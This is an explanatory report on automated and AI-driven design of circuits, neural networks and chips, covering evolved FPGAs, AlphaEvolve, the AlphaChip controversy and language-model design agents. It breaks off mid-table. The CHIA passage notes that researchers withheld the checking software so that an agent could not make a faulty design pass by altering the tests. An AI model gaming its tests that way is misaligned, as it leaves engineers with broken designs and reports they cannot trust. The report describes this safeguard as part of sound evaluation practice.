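In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, avoided simulators, which leave things out, by testing every candidate circuit on a real chip. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits software can rearrange. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, without a clock or any outside components. Each signal took a few nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while the tones had periods about five orders of magnitude longer.

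A string of 1,800 bits configured the 100 cells. Each generation had 50 circuits, and the best one passed unchanged into the next. To score a circuit, the equipment played it ten half-second tones and measured how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly, and the last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100.

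Only 32 cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed their values. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. A human designer would have excluded such effects because nobody could calculate them.

The same freedom made the circuit fragile. It worked across the experiment's 10 °C temperature range, but it began to make errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. Its timing depended entirely on the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. The 1997 paper also describes moving the circuit to another region of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7% and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The paper describes no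 move to other chips, though retellings often say the circuit failed on them. Thompson expected that it might, since no two chips are quite alike. For a more robust design, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures.

A faster computer would barely have sped up this experiment, because the tones had to play in real time. Testing 50 circuits per generation for five seconds each, over 5,000 generations, takes 14.5 days, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Fifty chips working in parallel could have cut the testing to about seven hours, but the circuits would then have had to work on different chips.

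Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center used simulation to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in 2006. Their program evolved instructions for bending and branching a wire, and standard antenna software scored the resulting designs. In tests, a pair of the evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional design. When the mission's orbit changed, the engineers altered the scoring and had a new prototype in about a month. Antennas suit this method because physicists know the relevant equations and a computer can solve them quickly and accurately.

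In 1993 the computer scientist Hugo de Garis published a plan to grow an artificial brain from a million small neural networks, or modules, on a machine that would simulate a grid of a trillion simple cells. Special hardware would evolve the modules, and people would connect them into a brain that could control a robot kitten. De Garis got his machine, which could evolve a module in seconds, but the project ended in the early 2000s without a working brain.

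Someone still had to decide what each module should do and write a test for it. If this had taken one person a day per module, 10,000 modules would have needed about 40 years of work, however fast the hardware was. Even if every module had passed its own test, the modules might not have worked together.

### Searching for better neural networks

In neural architecture search, a program chooses the structure of a neural network, such as the types of layers and the connections between them. This uses compute directly to improve AI methods, and it takes a lot of compute because scoring a candidate network normally requires training it.

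Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google made the approach well known in 2016. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to make rewarded choices more likely, to train a controller network that proposed designs for other networks. They trained each proposed network on a standard set of small photographs and used its accuracy as the controller's reward. The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) and took 28 days. Esteban Real and colleagues later compared reinforcement learning with evolution on equal hardware. Both methods reached similar final accuracy and beat random search, but evolution improved faster early on.

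| Search | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, reinforcement learning, 2016 | 800 GPUs for 28 days | 22,400 |
| Zoph and colleagues, reinforcement learning on smaller building blocks, 2017 | 500 GPUs for 4 days | 2,000 |
| Real and colleagues, evolution, 2018 | 450 GPUs for 7 days | 3,150 |
| Pham and colleagues, shared weights, 2018 | 1 GPU for under 16 hours | Under 0.7 |

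Hieu Pham and colleagues searched for network designs using over 30,000 times fewer GPU-days than Zoph and Le had two years earlier. They did this by letting all the candidates share one set of weights, so the program did not have to train each network from scratch. The two searches used different GPUs, but two years of hardware progress could account for only a small part of the reduction.

In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the clever search methods contributed. They picked architectures at random and stopped training the poor ones early. This did at least as well as the method of Pham and colleagues on two standard tests, and random search with shared weights did better still. Researchers had already limited these searches to sensible building blocks, so even a random choice was usually a decent network. Much of the apparent success of automated search therefore came from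 human knowledge of what to search through. Real's result shows that guided search can still help with different candidates and a different budget.

### AlphaEvolve

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that has language models propose the changes instead. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system picks an earlier program to modify and puts it in a prompt with some others as inspiration, along with their scores. A language model replies with edits, the evaluator scores the edited program, and the system stores the result in a database for later rounds.

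The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones. Like other evolutionary methods, AlphaEvolve has to avoid filling its database with near-copies of the current best program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve balances scores against diversity in features such as code length and complexity.

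When a search's proposals are better, it needs fewer of them and can test each one for longer. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions of proposals and could use at most about 20 minutes of one processor's time on each. AlphaEvolve needs thousands, so it can use around 100 compute-hours on each. A million tests of 20 minutes take about 333,000 hours, and 3,000 tests of 100 hours take 300,000. For a similar total, AlphaEvolve can run tests that previously needed too much compute, such as training a small model. It also saves compute by giving every candidate a quick test first and running the long tests only on those that pass. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with stronger language models, so progress in AI improves the search even on the same hardware.

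AlphaEvolve depends on a program that can check its answers, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand and concentrate on mathematics and computing. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49.

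Accounts differ on how much human work the setup takes. Google DeepMind's announcement post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. A mathematician who wants the largest object with a precisely defined property can use size as the score, but someone with a less well-defined goal has to invent a score and often learns what was wrong with it only from the results.

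Google DeepMind also reported gains in Google's own computing:

| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute on average |
| A matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| A kernel for attention, a central operation in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
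| An arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, so the training result shows how a large gain in one part can mean a small gain overall. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If total training time fell by only 1%, this kernel must have accounted for about 5% of it, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Google DeepMind says automation also saved engineers' time, because optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

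These results complete a version of the hardware loop, since a Gemini-based system made Gemini cheaper to train and changed a chip of the kind that runs it. But the gains were small. If price-performance doubles every two years, it rises by 0.7% in about a week and by 1% in about eleven days. They were also one-time gains, so AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding more to change the rate of progress.

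A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs. It had taken two days instead of months to find better rules for which data a processor's fast memory should discard. ArchAgent, which builds on AlphaEvolve, extends this kind of search to processor design. In Google's Spanner database, AlphaEvolve cut the extra data written to storage by 20%. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the semiconductor company Substrate used it to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

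All these figures come from Google or its customers. They cover successes but not the number of failed attempts or the compute the searches used, so outsiders can't calculate the net gain. A doubling at one company may also reflect poorly optimised original code more than AlphaEvolve's ability.

Other groups have reproduced the method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems of the same kind, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. In comparisons with equal settings and budgets, it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9. These tests support the claim that language models can guide an evolutionary search well without Google's private software. They cannot confirm the 0.7% and 1% results inside Google, because only Google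 has the data centres and the training code.

### Could enough compute re-run evolution?

The most ambitious argument for search is that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so a computer powerful enough to repeat the process could too. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers have used evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separate the claim that engineers can find their own route to intelligence from the claim that genetic algorithms on fast computers could repeat what evolution did. Both assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

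That assumption is difficult to test because of a selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who asks how likely it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Our own existence may therefore be weak evidence about the odds, and a computer that repeated Earth's history once might not produce intelligence.

The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Every evolved observer finds that evolution produced intelligence, so this observation is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-indication assumption, one's existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This favours the view that intelligence evolves easily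 so heavily that almost no biological evidence could outweigh it, an implication that Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge some people will find objectionable.

Under the first assumption, other species provide evidence that abilities such as memory and tool use are not extremely hard to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from our own line, and so did crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours later. These cases count as evidence because the selection effect guarantees success only among our own ancestors. They don't show how hard it was to evolve nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, or to get from a crow's abilities to ours.

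The next problem is the amount of compute. Shulman and Bostrom start from about 10^19 living insects, give each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to include other animals. This gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating a billion years of them in one year would require these speeds:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for each neuron | Speed needed, in FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 |
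| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 |

Their published range is 10^31 to 10^44, although the inputs they list give 10^34 at the low end. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10^16. Commodity computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century of progress would add about 15 orders of magnitude, and it would take about 140 years to reach the speed needed for the very simple neuron.

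Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. She assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at a time, each with a nervous system that performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, like a small worm's. Over a billion years this comes to roughly 10^41 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate for very simple model neurons is about a thousand times higher. Cotra gave this approach only 10% of the weight in her forecast because she thought people would probably find methods that needed less computation.

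A million chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second would need about three trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP. If chips doubled in speed every two years, it would take more than 80 years before a million of them could do this in one year.

Both estimates include only what happens in nervous systems. A real search would also have to simulate bodies and a world for them to live in, which evolution did not have to do. Using robots would avoid that simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom think repeating important steps in evolution might then take millions of years, because tests with robots, like Thompson's tests with tones, run in real time. They think it more likely that a simple artificial world would be enough, and perhaps better than a realistic one, if it were designed to reward reasoning. Nobody has shown which simple world would be enough.

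The fitness measure is just as hard to supply. A score that rewards only human-level intelligence would give the search no guidance in its early stages, like the all-or-nothing test of the 100-bit string. A score that rewards smaller achievements can lead the search to something other than intelligence. Even for his two tones, Thompson had to adjust the scoring formula because the search got stuck on useless circuits that earned small rewards by passing the input straight to the output. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction rather than intelligence, and the extra energy use and slower growth that come with larger brains often outweigh their benefits.

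Engineers could therefore use far less compute by selecting for intelligence directly, with tests that gradually become harder. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, avoiding evolution's inefficiencies could reduce the compute by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 orders would cut Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^16, which one of those chips could do in ten seconds. A reduction of 5 orders would leave 10^36 FLOP, which would take the million chips about 30 million years.

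## Can AI lay out and optimise circuits better than engineers?

Some chip design work has the clear scores that a search needs, such as the length of a circuit's wires, the power it uses and whether its signals arrive on time. Designers have used electronic design automation (EDA) software to improve these scores for decades. Since 2020, researchers at Google have claimed that an AI system that learns from earlier layouts can arrange the large parts of a circuit at least as well as engineers. Outside researchers who tested the public version found that engineers and older software usually did better.

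### The stages of chip design

| Stage | What engineers produce | Can a program score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The chip's purpose, speed, power limit and cost | Hardly, because it depends on what customers will want |
| Architecture | The main units, the sizes of the memories and the links between them | In part: a simulator can run sample programs, but nobody knows exactly what the finished chip will run |
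| Register-transfer level (RTL) | Code that describes what the circuits do at each clock step | In part: tests reveal mistakes, but passing them doesn't prove the code right |
| Verification | Evidence that the RTL matches the specification | In part: engineers can count the cases they tested but not the bugs they missed |
| Logic synthesis | A netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them | Yes: area, delay and power |
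| Placement and routing | A position for every component and a path for every wire | Yes: wire length, timing, power and area |
| Final checks | A design ready for tape-out, when the company sends it to be manufactured | Yes, but mostly as pass or fail |

Engineers often have to return to an earlier stage to fix problems found in a later one. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer who places a circuit's components and then waits up to 72 hours for EDA tools to evaluate the layout. The designer may then accept the layout, try another, or ask the RTL engineers to change their code so that the circuit is easier to place.

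The clearest scores therefore come late in the design process, but a change in architecture can affect performance much more than a change in layout. Mirhoseini's team hoped that fast automatic layout would help with both problems by letting engineers find out how much area and power many different architectures would need. It would also shorten chip design, which takes years and forces engineers to guess what AI models will need two to five years ahead.

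### How AlphaChip places a circuit

Google's system, named AlphaChip in 2024, works on placement. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) gave the fullest description of the method, and the 2021 *Nature* paper revised it slightly.

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a computing unit. Each block contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components (mostly memories), and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. There are 1,000! ways, more than 10^2,500, to place 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 positions. AlphaChip treats placement as a game in which each move places one macro.

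1. The program divides the block into a grid. The grids in the 2020 experiments averaged about 30 rows and 30 columns.
2. It sorts the macros from largest to smallest, because a large one might not fit later.
3. A neural network gives every grid cell a probability for the current macro. The program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area more than 60% full.
4. The program places the macro and moves on to the next, until none remain.
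5. A conventional program places the standard cells in a few thousand clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected clusters together, and it pushes overlapping clusters apart.
6. The finished layout receives a score, which serves as the reward. All the earlier moves earn nothing.

The reward in the Nature paper is

R = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density),

with λ and γ both set to 0.01. The program estimates the length of each connection as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that encloses the components it joins. If three components sit at (2, 3), (10, 5) and (6, 9), the rectangle is 8 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 14. Congestion measures how much of the space for wires a simple trial routing uses up, averaged over the worst 10% of grid cells. Density measures how tightly the components are packed. The 2020 version used density only as a limit and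 left it out of the reward.

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout. Annealing keeps every change that improves the score and some that worsen it, accepting fewer of these as the run goes on. On the first test block of 2020, AlphaChip's layout scored 0.047 for wire length and 0.87 for congestion, and the best annealed layout scored 0.048 and 1.21. AlphaChip's combined cost was about 7% lower (0.0557 versus 0.0601), mostly because it reduced congestion.

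The neural network must handle circuits of very different sizes. It represents each component by a list of numbers based on its type, dimensions, position and connections. For every connection, the network combines the numbers of the two components at its ends. It then updates each component's numbers using the average of the results for that component's connections. After several rounds of this, each component's numbers also reflect distant parts of the circuit. The team first trained this network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five circuits. They then removed its last layer and used the rest as the first part of the network that chooses positions.

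A second output of the network predicts the final reward from an unfinished layout. When a layout scores better than predicted, reinforcement learning makes the moves that led to it more likely, as in Zoph and Le's search for neural networks.

AlphaChip differs from earlier placement software mainly in its pre-training. It trained on 20 practice blocks for 48 hours before it received a new one. It could then lay out the new block in under a second, or train on it for up to six hours to produce a better layout. Layouts improved as the number of practice blocks rose from 2 to 5 to 20.

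### The proxy and the finished chip

The reward leaves out timing and power, which the designer wants to improve, because measuring them takes too long. Reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples, and 100,000 evaluations of 72 hours each, run one after another, would take more than 800 years. The program therefore needs a score it can calculate in a fraction of a second. Mirhoseini's team chose wire length partly because shorter wires tend to mean lower power and faster signals. Commercial tools measured timing and power only after AlphaChip had finished.

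The Nature paper reports those measurements for five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. It compares AlphaChip with Google's human designers and with RePlAce, academic software that spreads components out as if they were electric charges repelling one another. Counting the blocks on which AlphaChip did better gives this picture:

| Measure | Better than the human designers | Better than RePlAce |
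|---|---|---|
| Worst timing violation | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sum of all timing violations | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Area | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Power | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Wire length | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Across the five blocks, AlphaChip's layouts used about 4% less power and 3% less wire than the human ones. They used about 3% more wire than RePlAce's, but some of RePlAce's layouts were unusable because signals arrived too late. Mirhoseini and colleagues described AlphaChip's floorplans as "superior or comparable" to those of people in all key metrics, and reported that they took under six hours to produce instead of months. On these figures, the saving in engineers' time is a bigger gain than the improvement in the chip.

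Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Google went on to use 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 in the v5p (September 2021) and 25 in Trillium (October 2022). It used seven more in Axion, a general-purpose processor. They also report that AlphaChip's margin over human experts widened with each TPU generation. MediaTek, a chip company, announced that it had extended the method for its most advanced chips.

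### Tests outside Google

Google has never published the TPU blocks, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran Google's open-source code on public designs in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In the first version, presented at a conference in 2023, simulated annealing and commercial software beat Google's method. Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had not run the method as described in *Nature*. The group then redid the study, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the new version in December 2025.

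| Objection to the 2023 version | What the group did next |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, and also tried its own pre-training |
| 26 programs gathering experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 | Used 256 programs and still 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the recommended number of training rounds and repeated failed runs |
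| Test circuits used old 45 and 12 nanometre technology | Added 7 nanometre versions |

Only the objection about compute is open to much dispute. Both sides cite the same follow-up study by Google researchers. Goldie and colleagues point to its finding that more GPUs gave better layouts. But the study tested no more than 8 GPUs, and Cheng's group quotes its advice that the 8-GPU setup works well and that extra experience-gathering programs mainly save time.

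The main test covered three designs in three manufacturing technologies, for nine cases in all. Commercial software completed the wiring for every layout. Annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own proxy score in six cases and on wire length in seven, while AlphaChip more often had the smaller total timing violation. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the finished-chip measures in five of six cases, and no expert needed more than 12 hours for a design.

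The results for the 45 nanometre version of BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, show how poorly the proxy can predict the quality of the finished circuit. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Proxy score | Wire (metres) | Sum of timing violations (nanoseconds) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
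| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | – |

Annealing has the worst timing despite having the best proxy score, and the human expert has the best timing with the worst proxy score. AlphaChip's run would have cost about $2,100 at the cloud prices the group quotes, and the annealing run about $36.

One circuit could be a fluke, so the group also checked whether the proxy ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor, Ariane, in the same order as the finished measurements did. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total timing violations. Choosing the layout with the better proxy score from a random pair would therefore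 give the shorter wiring about 70% of the time and the better timing about 55% of the time, the latter barely better than chance.

Goldie and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this test that weak correlations are common in machine learning, and that language models become useful by training on the noisy task of guessing the next word. They also objected that the group had included only layouts with good proxy scores. That objection still has some force because the 2025 test kept a similar cut-off, and a proxy that fails to rank decent layouts may still separate them from terrible ones. But an engineer choosing a final layout has to rank the decent ones.

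### Did Google beat a weak opponent?

In the 2020 experiments, annealing, a method from the 1980s, took 18 hours, compared with at most six for AlphaChip, and produced layouts with 14% more wire and 24% more congestion. Cheng and colleagues built a stronger version of annealing that can move and shuffle macros as well as swap them, and that runs 80 searches at once. Nine times during the run, it replaces all the other layouts with copies of the best eight. With these changes, annealing did better than AlphaChip on most of the public circuits.

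The engineer Igor Markov centred his critique on the weakness of Google's comparisons. In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) objects that nobody outside Google knows how skilled its human designers were or how hard they tried. The Nature paper gives finished-chip measurements for the human layouts and RePlAce but not for annealing. RePlAce's inventors designed it to place millions of separate components, but according to Markov the Google team ran it on components grouped into clusters. He adds that Google's figure of "under six hours" leaves out the 48 hours of pre-training. That would add little time per block for a company that places hundreds of blocks, but a lot for one that places only a few.

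Markov also criticises AlphaChip's method. Annealing can move a macro after placing it, while AlphaChip places each one only once per attempt. AlphaChip also centres macros on a coarse grid, which forces small ones apart. On one public test circuit, a layout made with Google's method had 60% more wire than one made with RePlAce.

The Google team's strongest reply to the critics concerned pre-training, because a system that learns from experience should perform poorly without it. Goldie and colleagues report that on Ariane an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. Cheng's group could not reproduce this advantage on three versions of Ariane, where training from scratch took about as long to reach a good layout as starting from Google's pre-trained network. Google had also stated in its instructions for Ariane that training from scratch gave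 results comparable to or better than the published ones.

Pre-training did help on a harder case. The group joined four copies of Ariane into a circuit with 532 macros, and training from scratch failed on it every time. The pre-trained network succeeded after 189 hours, but annealing took only 10 hours and produced a layout with an estimated 12% less wire than the network's.

The results also varied between runs. Nine attempts to train AlphaChip from scratch on one version of Ariane gave total timing violations between 60 and 355 nanoseconds, and sometimes one run succeeded while another with identical settings on the same machine failed. The Nature paper gives a single timing figure per block for each method. With so much variation, a lead on five blocks could be partly luck, and Markov had complained that the paper included no test for this.

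### Nature's review and the private data

Nature added a note to the paper in September 2023 warning that its performance claims were in question. An article that had introduced the paper in the same issue was retracted by its author. After a second round of review, the journal removed the note in September 2024 and published an addendum by the Google team. Goldie and colleagues quote a letter from a Nature editor who wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum, the new name and the release of the pre-trained network on the same day.

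Markov thinks the addendum settled nothing. It added results for one more private TPU block but gave no details of the block. Google also did not disclose which circuits it had used to pre-train the released network, so he argues that outsiders cannot rule out overlap with the test circuits. If a test circuit was used in pre-training, AlphaChip's results on it would look better than they should, which makes its losses to annealing harder to excuse.

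People on all sides have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the work on AlphaChip and later founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that applies AI to chip design. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego group, helped create RePlAce. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. According to Goldie and colleagues, he also did not disclose that he had helped write one of the two studies his critique relies on, an unpublished paper from a second team at Google. A Google committee had declined to publish that paper because it judged that the experiments did not support the conclusions.

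A researcher whom Google dismissed in 2022 alleged in a lawsuit that the work was fraudulent, and Markov writes that the allegations still stand. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher admitted having no evidence for his suspicion. Nature's review ended without a correction. Whether the layouts are good depends on the experiments, not on the lawsuit or the review.

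The critics have shown that on public circuits a well-built older method usually matches or beats the public version of AlphaChip using a small fraction of the computing. Their evidence is strong because anyone can rerun most of it, and other researchers have independently replicated the annealing results. But public circuits differ from Google's. The 7 nanometre technology in the main test is an academic model of a manufacturing process, and the one real 7 nanometre circuit that Google released lacks the data needed to measure timing.

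Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of TPUs. Markov suggested that the company might have put inferior layouts into the chips to support the paper. Goldie and colleagues reply, sensibly, that the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and that its engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip. The repeated use is good evidence that the layouts worked and saved effort, but it doesn't show that they beat what the best commercial software or a better annealing program would have produced on the same blocks.

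In an unpublished experiment in May 2020, the Google team had engineers rank anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks and lost on 4, with 3 ties. It beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with 4 ties. AlphaChip most often produced the best layout, followed by the human experts and then the commercial tools. If the result holds, AlphaChip may be much better on the kind of block it was trained on. Outsiders can't check the result because they don't have the blocks or the layouts, and Google says the vendors' licences forbid it from publishing such comparisons in detail. The commercial tools have also improved since then.

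### Tool settings, adders and radio chips

A placement program does one step of an engineer's work, while DSO.ai, a Synopsys product, searches over the settings of existing design tools, such as how much extra power to accept for more speed. Each trial runs the real tools, which is slow but lets the search optimise the final measurements rather than a rough proxy. Goldie and colleagues list, among the work that followed AlphaChip, an article about DSO.ai on Amazon's cloud whose title promises lower power and a faster route to market. The article promotes a product on sale, and restrictive licences make it hard for customers to test such promises publicly.

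Nvidia has applied reinforcement learning to arithmetic circuits, which are much smaller than a TPU block. When a circuit adds two 64-bit numbers, each position may need a carry from the one before. The simplest adder passes carries along one position at a time, through up to 64 steps. An adder that combines carries in a tree can finish in 6 levels, since 2^6 = 64, but it needs more gates and wires. There are an enormous number of designs between these extremes. Nvidia's program adds or removes one link of the tree at a time, and a synthesis tool measures the area and delay of the result. Nvidia says the program found smaller adders than commercial tools did at the same speed. This task avoids two of AlphaChip's difficulties, because the circuits are small enough to synthesise many times and a program can check that each one still adds correctly.

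In radio chip design, engineers still do by hand much of what software does elsewhere. Radio chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links, and at their frequencies the shape of a piece of metal affects the signal. Engineers normally start from a few familiar symmetrical shapes. A program could instead divide a patch of metal into 20 × 20 squares and keep or remove each one, which gives 2^400, or about 10^120, possible patterns. No engineer would think to draw most of them. As with NASA's antennas, the physics is well understood, so software can score any pattern.

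Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, described his group's AI-designed radio chips in a 2026 IEEE Spectrum article. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, the AI works without human templates. Sengupta reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Prototypes are better evidence than simulations, but Sengupta is assessing his own group's chips.

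Sengupta does not expect his tools to replace engineers. In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, he says the tools should take over routine work and leave people free to invent. His group had by then designed metal structures and the amplifier circuits around them, but designing an entire wireless chip was still a goal. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) reports a grant of nearly $10 million for a joint project with industry to automate more of the design process.

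USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) notes that earlier work, including Princeton's, shaped a single layer of metal, while a modern chip can have up to two dozen. Chenna, a researcher at the University of Southern California, has extended the approach with algorithms that shape several layers together. His university says this makes the chips faster and much smaller, which saves money when a square millimetre costs between $5,000 and $200,000. But better radio chips would do little to make AI's own calculations cheaper.

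## How much of a chip can AI now design and program?

AlphaChip and Nvidia's adder program search for good solutions to tasks that engineers have already defined. Language models can take on more of the earlier design work, because engineers describe a chip's circuits in code. Systems built on these models have produced layouts of small processors from less than a page of instructions, and OpenAI used its own models to improve parts of a large AI chip. In the projects with the best evidence, people still chose the architecture, and most of the measured gains apply to individual components. AI can add usable compute sooner by writing better programs for existing chips than by designing new ones.

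### How a design agent works

An agent is a language model that can run other programs, read their output and decide what to do next. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) connected agents to chip-design tools and gave one agent the common engineering job of adding new instructions to BOOM, an open-source processor core. BOOM uses RISC-V, a free standard for the basic commands a processor carries out.

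1. The engineer supplies a specification of the new instructions and a reference program that gives the correct result for each one.
2. The model reads the specification and edits the processor's RTL code.
3. Other software builds a simulation of the new circuit and runs a small set of tests. If one fails, the model gets a record of the failure and revises its code.
4. The software checks that the processor's old instructions still work.
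5. It runs long random mixtures of old and new instructions and compares the results with the reference. Meanwhile a synthesis tool measures the circuit's area and delay.
6. Any mismatch sends the design back to the model.

Claude Opus 4.7, the model in this loop, needed one to six rounds to implement each of three groups of instructions, and its fees were $5 to $46 per group. One group made a standard set of programs run 5.6% faster and another 3.5% faster, while the processor's area grew by at most about 6%. People had already designed the instructions and the processor, so the agent's job was to implement a known idea correctly.

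Running random tests to check the design took between half and two-thirds of the machine time, and generating the tests took most of the rest. The researchers gave the model no access to the checking software, so it could not make a faulty design pass by changing the tests.

In a second experiment, an agent tried to shorten the core's slowest signal path, which limits its clock speed. In less than five days, and for $202 in fees, the agent raised the estimated clock speed from 47 to 95 MHz. The revised core did about 3% less work per clock cycle, but it would still have run programs almost twice as fast.

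Those estimates assume a 130 nanometre manufacturing process whose details are public. When Cui and colleagues synthesised the same designs for a commercial 16 nanometre process, only the agent's first change helped, improving the slowest path by about 70%. The agent had optimised for the older process because the researchers could not give the newer one's confidential data to a public AI model. AlphaChip similarly improved a score that only partly matched the finished chip. A chip company could avoid the confidentiality problem by running a model on its own machines.

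### What the benchmarks measure

*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), or CVDP, is a set of 783 problems that human experts wrote in 13 categories of chip design and verification. Verilog is a widely used language for RTL. A model answers some problems in a single reply, and for others it is meant to work as an agent, exploring files and testing its code before submitting it.

*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) reports the first full test of agents on CVDP. The table gives the share of problems that some of the models solved on their first attempt.

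| Model | Single-reply problems | Agent problems, all information supplied and no tools | Agent problems, with basic tools |
|---|---|---|---|
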